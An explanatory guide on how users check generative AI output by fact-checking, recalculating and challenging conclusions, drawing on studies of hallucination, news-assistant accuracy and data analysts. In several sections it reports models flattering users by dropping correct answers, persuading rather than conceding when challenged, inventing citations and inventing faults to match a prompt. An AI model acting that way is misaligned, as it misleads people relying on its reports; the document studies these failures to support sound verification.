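# How expert users verify generative AI output by fact-checking, exposing errors and challenging conclusions

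## Three ways of scrutinising AI output

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. For written work, it is usually a large language model (LLM, or "the model" for short), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Lawyers use these systems to draft briefs, consultants to write recommendations and programmers to generate code, and all of them have to decide how far to rely on the output. Verification is any work a person does to find out whether the output is right before relying on it.

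AI output needs fact-checking because its polish is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers then asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a specific, believable title and a year, but every title and year was wrong. Such mistakes have reached courtrooms. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research full of invented cases that they believed were real.

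### Why fluent text can be false

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern to people's birthdays. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little else to help it distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least roughly 20% of birthday facts wrong.

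The bound is a special case of a more general result. Take a pile of texts, half valid and half random errors, and sort it by whether the model assigns each text a probability above a set threshold. Some texts will land on the wrong side. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

error rate of the model's own output ≳ 2 × share of texts sorted wrongly.

This short form omits correction terms that are small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, as with birthdays. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

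Later training could teach a model to produce "I don't know" instead. But most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance scores zero, so developers who tune for these scores end up with models that guess. The guesses are also specific ("September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn"), and people tend to take precision as a sign of knowledge.

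*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two explanations to this one: a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of such errors on every possible input, and the finding that human raters, whose preferences shape later training, favour answers that agree with them. But there is evidence that larger models have fairly accurate internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The proof also matters less than it may seem to someone who has to sign a document, because it rules out only an error rate of zero, and the actual rate could still be one in ten or one in a million.

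### The kinds of error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for content that a model invents and presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist, but definitions vary. Kalai and colleagues include any plausible falsehood, even a wrong count of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" (there is one; DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials). In *HalluHard*, a test of models in long conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) limit the word to claims unsupported by a source or by what the model has learned, and treat arithmetic errors as a separate kind of failure. The narrower definition suits someone checking a document, because invented sources and arithmetic errors require different checks.

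When generative AI invents something outright in programming, it is often a software package, so the generated code tries to load a ready-made component that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate had not visibly improved in two years.

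False claims about a real source are harder to spot. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a real set of test questions, but said it covered time-sensitive knowledge. Its creators actually require answers that do not change over time. A reader who only confirms that the reference exists will miss the error. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content is wrong. On their 950 starting questions in law, research, medicine and coding, the hallucination rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 60% without web search and still about 30% with it.

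Those figures are alarming, but they come from questions chosen to be hard. On an older test of well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got down to around 1% without web search, according to the same paper. The gap between 1% and 60% probably has more to do with the obscurity of the questions than with the models. This is a particular problem for specialists, whose questions tend to be obscure.

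Users can find wrong calculations without consulting an outside source. Checking the stated facts won't reveal an omission, since a contract summary may be accurate in every line and still lack the termination clause. Output can also draw a conclusion that its facts, though correct, do not support. Tests that check each claim separately largely miss these last two faults. Fan and colleagues, for example, divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they can extract and verify. A missing clause is not a claim, so output with a low hallucination rate can still give bad advice.

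### An example: the Brand A memo

Suppose a retail manager asks a model which of the company's clothing brands to invest in. The resulting memo recommends Brand A. It cites a figure for the size of the market and credits an industry report. It then states that Brand A's sales rose "35%", from $40 million to $52 million, and bases its recommendation on that growth alone.

The market figure may be invented, or the report may be real but contain a different number. The growth rate is wrong because an increase of $12 million on $40 million is 30%. The memo omits profit, debt and the performance of the other brands. Even with both numbers corrected, growth alone would not justify the investment.

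### Fact-checking, exposing errors and challenging

Steven Randazzo and colleagues divided scrutiny into three forms in a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who were trying to validate answers to a business problem from OpenAI's GPT-4. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, describe users who "fact-checked, exposed flaws or pushed back". Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, calls the second form "exposing inconsistencies". This is slightly narrower than exposing flaws, because an inconsistency requires two things that disagree. The working definitions below stay closer to inconsistency.

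Fact-checking means testing whether a single claim in the output is true, ideally against a source independent of the model. In the memo, a user can check the market figure by confirming that the industry report exists and reading what number it contains. They can also check the accounts to see whether sales were $40 million and $52 million. Fact-checking will probably not reveal the wrong percentage, unless the accounts state a growth rate.

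Exposing errors means showing that the output contradicts itself, its data or its instructions. A simple example is recalculating the growth rate, which anyone with a calculator can do. The method is limited because it takes the inputs as given. If the memo had contained false sales figures and a percentage that correctly followed from them, recalculating would not have revealed the error.

Challenging ("pushing back" in the study of consultants) means disputing the conclusion or its reasoning. Here the manager asks why growth should decide the matter, whether Brand A is profitable, and how the other brands did. Challenging is the most likely of the three to catch omissions because it starts from what a good recommendation would need rather than what the page contains.

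One form of scrutiny can lead to another. If Brand B grew by 32%, misreporting 30% as 35% puts the wrong brand on top, and a correction that seemed pedantic becomes a reason to challenge the whole recommendation. The same error would not affect the ranking if Brand B had shrunk.

Other professionals describe their checking in similar terms. Software engineering researchers surveyed in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) associated double-checking with manual inspection and comparison with outside sources, and some included criticism of the results. One routinely checked that a passage kept its meaning after a model had rewritten it. This is exposing errors in the sense above, because a change in meaning violates the instruction to rephrase. These practices match the consultants' three forms only loosely, but they suggest that the division is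 not unique to consulting.

### Inside and outside the chat

Each form can happen in two places. Inside the chat, the user puts the doubt to the model that wrote the output. Outside, the user tests the output by sources, tools or people independent of that conversation. With the Brand A memo, the possibilities are these:

| | Inside the chat | Outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Ask the model where the market figure comes from | Open the industry report and read the figure |
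| Exposing errors | Point out that $40 million to $52 million is not 35% | Recalculate the growth in a spreadsheet |
| Challenging | Object that growth alone does not justify investing | Put the recommendation to a colleague who knows the brands' margins |

Working inside the chat is quicker, and it may well be enough for a slip like the percentage, since the user can confirm the corrected figure at a glance. For the market figure, it is almost useless by itself, because the reply comes from the same system and needs checking as much as the original did.

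A model's early mistake can also lead it to make further ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false explanation. When the researchers presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore often identify errors that they had supported with false claims after giving an answer. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

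In the study of consultants, GPT-4 also met objections with more persuasion. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, and Stackpole (2026) both report that the researchers therefore advise encouraging fact-checking outside the chat interface. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate LLM-based systems that criticise the output of others. A judge agent, or the same model in a fresh conversation, does not fit neatly into either column of the table. The earlier exchange does not influence it, but it may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training text. The industry report has no such connection to the memo, unless its authors used a model to write the report.

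### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: a miss, which is letting an error through, and a false alarm, which is rejecting correct output. The manager who reads "35%" and moves on has missed an error. Striking out a correct market figure because it differs from one the manager remembers from five years ago would be a false alarm. Counting only misses overrates suspicious reviewers, because someone who rejects everything misses no errors but also gets no use out of the model.

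Fan and colleagues criticise an earlier automatic fact-checker for reading only the short snippets a search engine returns. It may reject a true claim because the supporting passage lies deep in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to agree. People who check by glancing at search results run the same risk. Reading the full source is better but not perfect. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours judging more than 120 claims against the academic papers cited, and they agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about content.

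False alarms do extra harm when users raise them in the chat. Models tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), so a mistaken objection can make them abandon a correct answer.

Users often miss errors because they decide not to check the output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 members of the US public. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The paper points out that suspicion is a poor trigger for checking when errors are hard to see. For example, an incorrect "35%" looks no more suspicious than the correct "30%".

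### What makes a user an expert

Knowledge of the subject, of the model and of how to check all helps, but one person may not have all three. A buyer with twenty years in clothing will see at once that growth without margins means little, but may miss the wrong percentage. An auditor from another industry will recalculate the percentage out of habit, but may accept the recommendation. An engineer who builds language models knows that they tend to invent obscure market figures, but might not know which industry report to trust.

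The available evidence comes from people who are not professionals, so it can only suggest how these abilities differ. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, found that 91.6% endorsed verification, while reported growth in the ability to evaluate accuracy was lower. Students in the interviews described sensible methods, such as counting by hand, running the code and going back to the original sources. One stressed that judging the result takes knowledge of the discipline, which checking routines do not supply.

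Familiarity with the tools has mixed effects too. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.64 times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with unfamiliar respondents, but also 2.34 times the odds of placing high trust in its results. Subject knowledge can become a reason not to check. One respondent reported always checking when unsure, but perhaps not when confident of knowing the topic well enough to recognise an error. That confidence may be justified when a claim contradicts what an expert knows, but the expert is much less likely to catch a plausible figure they have never seen before.

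## Fact-checking claims against outside sources

Many people know that they should check AI output but are less sure how. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, a quarter of those who gave a usable answer about checking described comparing results with other sources, often through a search engine. Other respondents wanted instructions, including quick and easy ways to check. The basic procedure has four steps:

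1. Split the output into separate claims.
2. Mark the claims that matter to the decision.
3. For each marked claim, ask whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, whether it is current and whether it is reliable.
4. Record the result.

The first step is to split the output into separate claims, because a sentence can contain several and just one of them might be false. "Brand A's sales rose 35%, from $40 million to $52 million" contains three: two sales figures and a percentage. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so "it grew last year" becomes "Brand A's sales grew in 2025".

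A claim matters if the decision would change were it false. The four questions in the third step then catch different faults. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC collected hundreds of faulty AI answers to questions about the news. These examples come from EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) and its companion, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025):

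| Question | How an AI answer failed it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article, and the EU has no policy of that name. |
| Does it contain the claim? | Gemini described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. |
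| Is it current? | Copilot gave NATO 30 members and correctly cited a news story from 2023. By the time it answered, in 2025, NATO had 32. |
| Is it reliable? | Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about China's exports. |

The NATO answer passes the first two tests. A reader who opened the link would have found the number 30 in a real story by a reputable broadcaster, and might well have stopped checking.

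The record needs only one line per claim, with the claim's wording, the page or table that the checker read, the date and a verdict. The possible verdicts should include "not found" as well as "supported" and "contradicted", because sometimes the checker finds nothing either way. When ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, many of the numbers were in neither of its sources, and the journalist found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were true. Such figures should be marked "not found" because they are not safe to rely on, even though nobody has shown that they are false.

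### Checking the market figure

Suppose the Brand A memo reads "The US market for casual clothing is worth $80 billion" and cites a trade association's annual report. The memo's recommendation depends only on growth, so an error in this figure wouldn't affect the argument. But the figure does matter if the manager wants to know how much room Brand A has left to grow.

The manager first looks for the report on the association's own website, without using any link in the memo. The report exists, and a search inside it for "80 billion" finds the number in a table whose heading shows that it covers the United States and Canada together. ChatGPT made a similar mistake about bird flu when it gave a total of seven cases for "the UK and Europe", although seven was the number for the UK alone. For the second test, the manager therefore has to read the heading, the units and the footnotes as well as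 find the number.

The next check is the date. The report with the $80 billion figure is three years old, and the latest edition puts the US market at $66 billion. The memo's phrase "is worth" refers to the present, so the old edition couldn't have supported the claim even if its figure had covered the right region.

Assessing a source's reliability takes more judgement. An association of clothing companies has some reason to make its market look large, and it may define casual clothing broadly. The manager can look up how the association counted, then compare its figure with government retail statistics, which officials collect separately. Three news articles that repeat the association's figure would add no evidence, since they all rely on the same report.

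The entry might read: "Contradicted. $80 billion is for the US and Canada, from an old edition. Latest US figure $66 billion." The memo overstated the market by about a fifth. If the manager had found no such report, the verdict would have been "not found", and the figure would have had to come out of the memo until someone found a source.

### Why a link is only a start

A link supplied by the model gives the reader a place to start checking a claim, but it is weak evidence that the claim is true. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes tools that fabricated links or cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Invented references have also turned up in courts and in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government.

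Real links can be just as unhelpful. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine VRT sources but used only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak and one about first-class train seats. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Quotations also need checking. Perplexity gave the BBC an account of a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham that contained three false quotations. One reworded a union leader's statement, and the BBC could not find the other two in the cited sources.

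An impressive list of sources might even be a bad sign. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. It concluded that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the finding depends on how well that model spots errors. But it would explain why citations reassure people who never open them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

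Even if a linked page exists and supports the claim, the model selected that page, and its answer may omit others that disagree. So after reading the linked page, a careful checker searches for the claim independently.

### Why "is this true?" is a weak check

Asking the model whether its claim is true takes a few seconds and can expose errors, because Zhang and colleagues found that models can often recognise their own false claims. This check helps much less with an obscure figure that the model never learned.

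A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little a "yes" can be worth. Suppose one in five of the model's market figures is false. When asked, the model confirms 95% of the true figures and 80% of the false ones. The chance that a confirmed figure is false is then

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Before the manager asked, the chance that the figure was false was 20%. If the model confirmed only 10% of its false figures, its confirmation would lower that chance to below 3%, and asking would be well worthwhile. The manager can't tell which of these models they are using.

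A model can also mislead users by denying something true. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station after a spacecraft malfunction extended their planned eight-day visit. Users also cannot expect a model to warn them by declining to answer, since the EBU and BBC counted refusals to only 17 of 3,113 questions.

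It is more useful to ask the model which organisation would publish such a figure, and then look for it there. If the model suggests the wrong organisation, the search will fail and the manager will notice.

### How professional fact-checkers read

Professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar sources using a method that is the opposite of careful reading. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), by education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, describes this method. They observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and searched for information on social and political questions.

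In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both had official-sounding names and professional-looking websites.

Historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by its design, logo, domain name and references. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the site after a quick look and opening new browser tabs to find out what other sources had written about the organisation. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site the more reliable, while many historians thought both sites were reliable and most students preferred the College's. Across the tasks, the fact-checkers reached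 better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time.

The historians' results are uncomfortable for other experts. Historians evaluate documents for a living, but close reading of a page works badly when the page's owner controls everything on it. The study included only ten fact-checkers, however, and the task with the two medical organisations suits people who look beyond appearances. It also predates ChatGPT by several years, so it can't show how well lateral reading works on AI output.

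The method also seems to work on sources a chatbot cites. When Czech Radio asked why Ukraine's president does not wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both used a site that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation. Someone who read only that site would probably not learn of that designation.

A chatbot's answer is harder to evaluate than a website because it has no logo or "about" page, so a vertical reader has only the prose to go on. Lateral reading here means leaving the chat to check other sources in new tabs. Unlike in 2019, those tabs may also contain AI output, including the summary above the search results. Two pages that agree may repeat the same model's mistake, so it is more important to trace a figure back to whoever first collected it.

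News organisations have turned this attitude into rules. In guidance from August 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as "unvetted source material". Under that rule, an AI answer, like a tip from a stranger, may be a good reason to start reporting, but it has to meet the agency's sourcing standards before publication.

### What journalists found in AI answers

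The EBU and BBC study indicates how often such checks find problems. In May and June 2025, 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers chose questions that audiences had asked and did not try to trick the assistants. The 271 journalists who rated the 2,709 answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They called an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

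Of all the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. A true answer can still count as a sourcing failure if its link is missing or leads to the wrong page, so 31% is not the share of false answers. Among the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate calculated from the study's counts is about 18%. The rate of accuracy issues varied much less, staying between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

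The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result, because each one began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to anything by that broadcaster. The journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable attributions of this kind in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Users who don't name a preferred source might see fewer of them.

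The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names does not remove that interest, although staff at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue had clear evidence. I trust the individual examples more than the exact percentages.

The results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Checking is more important for numbers that have changed several times, such as a death toll, than for stable ones.

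The assistants have changed since then. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in mid-2025, though the comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants. There seems to be no second international round yet, because the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

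A smaller test from 2026 suggests that chatbots still give out-of-date answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article on the test, reports that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established falsehoods. But DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

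Gemini made a less obvious error on 4 August, when it said 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was right, but the result included people who arrived on 1 August. A user can catch the error by comparing Gemini's answer with the published figure for January to June.

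Some chatbots also gave different answers on different days. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when England won the women's European Championship. Repeating a question can therefore expose an unreliable answer, but a model may also give the same outdated answer every time.

### Who judges claims correctly

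In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) tested how well people other than journalists judge a chatbot's claims. They describe a 13-item questionnaire about three tendencies: verifying AI output, wanting to understand how the systems work, and reflecting on the wider consequences of using them. In the last of six studies, they tested whether people's scores predicted their accuracy on an actual task.

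The researchers recruited 191 adults online, aged 19 to 78. Each participant saw 12 statements in a chatbot window, six true and six false, and marked them correct, incorrect or unsure. Six statements had a working link to a relevant page, two had a link to an irrelevant page, two had a broken link and two had no usable link. The researchers shuffled the links among the statements for each participant so that a statement's link wouldn't make it easier for everyone.

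People who scored higher on the questionnaire were modestly more accurate. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.9 percentage point increase in accuracy, which is less than one more statement right out of 12. Scores explained about 6% of the variation in accuracy. High scorers also reported checking more statements and using more methods, but these links were even weaker.

The difference was largest on the six statements for which the chatbot had supplied no usable evidence. There, each extra point on the scale was associated with 10.3 percentage points more accuracy. On the six with a good link, the overall score did not significantly predict accuracy, although the questions about verification alone did (4.7 percentage points). Lau and colleagues take this to mean that high scorers treated a missing or useless link as a reason to look elsewhere, even though they had been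 told they did not need search engines or other AI tools.

That is plausible, but the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how they had checked. Some participants may have already known the answers, and ten named sources such as their own memory when asked about their methods. The scoring also treated "unsure" as a mistake, though it can be the right verdict for a professional with a broken link and no time to search, because it keeps an unsupported figure out of a document. The study is better evidence that people with a questioning disposition tend to be more accurate than that any particular way of checking improves accuracy.

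### What fact-checking does not find

Fact-checking would not reveal that the Brand A memo omits profit and debt, and it does not reveal similar gaps in answers about the news. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, the answer cited two sources from the Kremlin and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist objected that these sources omit the two constitutional changes that made the length of his presidency possible. A reader could confirm every date in such an answer without learning about those changes. In the EBU and BBC study, 14% of answers had significant problems with missing context.

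Omissions can do more damage than a wrong number. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right but still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

Fact-checking can also miss a bad inference if the statements behind it are true. The Georgian public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity answered that the broadcaster's website had no information on the subject, and concluded that "according to" the website he had not. A checker who searched the site would have confirmed that it had no information, but this didn't justify the conclusion.

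## Exposing errors in calculations, logic and data

Perplexity's bad inference about Elon Musk was visible in the answer itself, to anyone who noticed that a website's silence is not a denial. Many other faults also show up without an outside source, because the output disagrees with itself, with the data behind it or with the user's instructions. There are six main ways to look for such disagreements:

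1. Recalculate a figure.
2. Compare statements within the output.
3. Trace a result back to the input data.
4. Try a case with a known answer.
5. Change one input and see whether the result moves as it should.
6. Compare the output with the instructions to find omissions.

Users can try known cases and change inputs only with something that calculates, such as a spreadsheet or program. The other methods also work on plain text, such as the Brand A memo.

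### Recalculating the memo's growth figure

The memo puts Brand A's growth at "35%", from $40 million to $52 million. Growth is the increase divided by the starting figure:

(52 − 40) ÷ 40 = 0.30, or 30%.

Rounding can't explain the gap. If the memo rounded both sales figures to the nearest million, true growth could be anywhere between about 27% and 33%, so the stated 35% is still too high. A stated rate of 31% would have been compatible with the sales figures, and a reviewer who rejected it would have been mistaken.

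Recalculating shows that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. If sales had reached $54 million, 35% would be correct and $52 million would be the mistake. So the manager has to check the sales figures against the accounts that the model worked from. If the accounts confirm both figures, the percentage must be wrong.

The manager next looks for everything in the memo that depends on the 35%. A sales forecast that assumes the same growth next year would fall from $70.2 million to $67.6 million at the corrected rate. The recommendation may also change, because if Brand B grew by 32%, the memo's reasoning now favours Brand B.

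Checking whether statements conflict may not require arithmetic. A memo might call Brand A the company's largest brand on page one and list Brand C's sales as $60 million on page three, which is a contradiction if Brand A sold less. Conflicting statements can be pages apart, so it helps to pick one quantity, search for every mention of it and read the mentions side by side.

### Testing a spreadsheet

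Suppose the manager now asks the model for a spreadsheet that calculates growth for twenty brands. Testing the formula is quicker than recalculating every row by hand, which the manager would have to repeat whenever the figures changed.

A useful test case is one where a likely mistake would change the answer. For example, the manager can enter an imaginary brand whose sales double from $10 million to $20 million, which is 100% growth. If the formula divides by the new sales instead of the old, the spreadsheet will show 50%. A brand with flat sales would be a poor test because the right and wrong formulas both give 0%.

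Changing one input can expose errors even when the checker doesn't know the right answer. Raising Brand A's earlier sales should lower its growth, and changing Brand B's sales should not affect Brand A's growth. If the manager raises Brand A's latest sales from $52 million to $60 million and its growth stays at 30%, the model probably entered a fixed number instead of a formula. Programmers automate such checks as software tests, and a formal proof can cover every possible input.

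All these tests should use the formula as it stands in the spreadsheet, because the model's description might be right even if the formula is wrong.

### Finding what is missing

To find omissions, the user can list everything the instructions asked for and mark where the output covers each item. The manager asked which of the company's brands to invest in, but the memo discusses only one, so the user would see that the others are missing. The memo also leaves out profit and debt, but the user wouldn't find that omission with this check because the manager never mentioned them. Looking for gaps of that kind is part of challenging the memo's conclusions.

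Omissions can be the main problem even when everything in an answer is true. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and experts' answers to the same questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's long answers left out 68 pieces of information that the experts had included, but contained nothing invented or distorted. They also added 51 pieces of information that the papers supported but the experts had not mentioned.

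Most of the models' omissions were minor, except on questions about research methods, where the models often failed to consider the sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the paper. A reader who checked only what Gemini wrote would have found nothing wrong.

### How data analysts check AI output

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data analysis experience check the work of Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about data. The participants worked at a large software company, in jobs ranging from software engineer to finance manager. Thirteen were at most somewhat comfortable with programming.

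The researchers selected errors that Code Interpreter had made on its own. They ran questions written by data scientists through the tool and chose eight answers that contained errors and two that did not. In one case, the tool had to find how many products bought in November were returned. It counted every returned unit instead of each distinct product, which in the researchers' illustration gives five instead of two.

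Participants saw the tool's explanation, its code and tables of the data at each stage. They could not ask it follow-up questions, so they did everything outside the chat. Gu and colleagues distinguish between checking the procedure (what the AI did) and checking the data (whether the numbers make sense).

Reading the tool's procedure and reading the data can expose different errors. In one task, the tool had to find the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai. It compared the single cheapest flight at each time of day instead of the average prices. One participant worked out the necessary steps independently, then read the tool's procedure and saw that it didn't calculate an average. In another task, the tool had to list the five top-rated Nivea products, but it left out those sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". Selecting "Nivea" looks reasonable in the procedure, so the error only becomes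 apparent when someone reads the column of brand names.

Gu and colleagues recorded 52 checks, and analysts began 41 of them with the procedure. The researchers report that analysts then shifted towards the data once they noticed an issue, but I think the counts support this only weakly. On 31 occasions, analysts had noticed an issue but not yet confirmed an error, and on 17 of these they looked mainly at the data next. They had been concentrating on the procedure beforehand in only 13 of those 17.

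Some of the best checks took seconds. One participant became suspicious because 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. But quick checks can also give false reassurance. One participant wanted to see whether the percentages in a table added up to 100. The tool had calculated them so that each row added up to 100, when each column should have.

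In the most instructive failure, which involved the returned products, a participant looked through the original data and used the tool's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The participant accepted the tool's result because it matched this expected answer. But the expected answer came partly from the same faulty procedure, so the match was weak evidence that the result was correct. Writing down a rough answer before reading the AI's explanation is safer.

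The study is early evidence. It describes how people check but doesn't measure how many errors they catch. The participants also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because the researchers had shown them an error in the practice task and most of the later tasks contained one too. Someone who has accepted fifty correct spreadsheets in a row may check the next one much less carefully.

### Blind spreadsheet users

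In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools on spreadsheets of inflation data or student marks. All 12 checked the output. Their methods included sorting and searching the cells, asking the same model for its code or reasoning, and drawing on what they already knew about the data. Nine also gave the output to a second model.

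The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks, such as charts with wrong data points and cells with the wrong colours. Participants missed about half of the visual errors. They used screen readers, which move through a spreadsheet one cell at a time, so sighted users would probably notice a missing chart much sooner. The result is weak evidence of how often sighted analysts miss errors, but it shows that people can check every time and still miss many.

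Participants sometimes became confident in a wrong answer when a second model or chat agreed with the first, because models tend to make similar mistakes. This problem with second opinions probably occurs more widely.

### Asking a model to find the errors

Several tests suggest that models miss errors a patient person could find, which is a reason not to leave the whole check to a model. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts with 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary review request and 22.2% when the request emphasised verification. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, found almost none of the inconsistent numbers. Neither model is among the strongest now available, so better ones may well find more.

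*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested whether a model could trace entries in a table back to the documents they came from. The researchers planted errors in the table and asked the model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also failed to notice that the researchers had swapped the entries of two columns and swapped rows, which together left 40 cells wrong. The researchers also inserted four random passages that were not in the documents, and the model caught only one. For two of the others, it cited specific pages as the source, but a person who opened those pages would have seen at once that the passages were not there.

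Models can also report errors that do not exist, especially if the prompt implies how many there are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o found only one of the four mistakes in a short text. When the prompt implied that there were six, the model reported six by adding five trivial or imaginary faults, such as the spacing around punctuation, and still missed the other three real mistakes. It is therefore better to ask a model to "list any errors" than to "find the six errors", and to confirm each one before changing anything.

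People who check with a model's help may do no better than people who check alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), participants looked for signs of poor writing in software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do. Those without ChatGPT scored about 8% higher than those with it on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the study does not establish that ChatGPT made people worse, but it shows no sign of improvement either.

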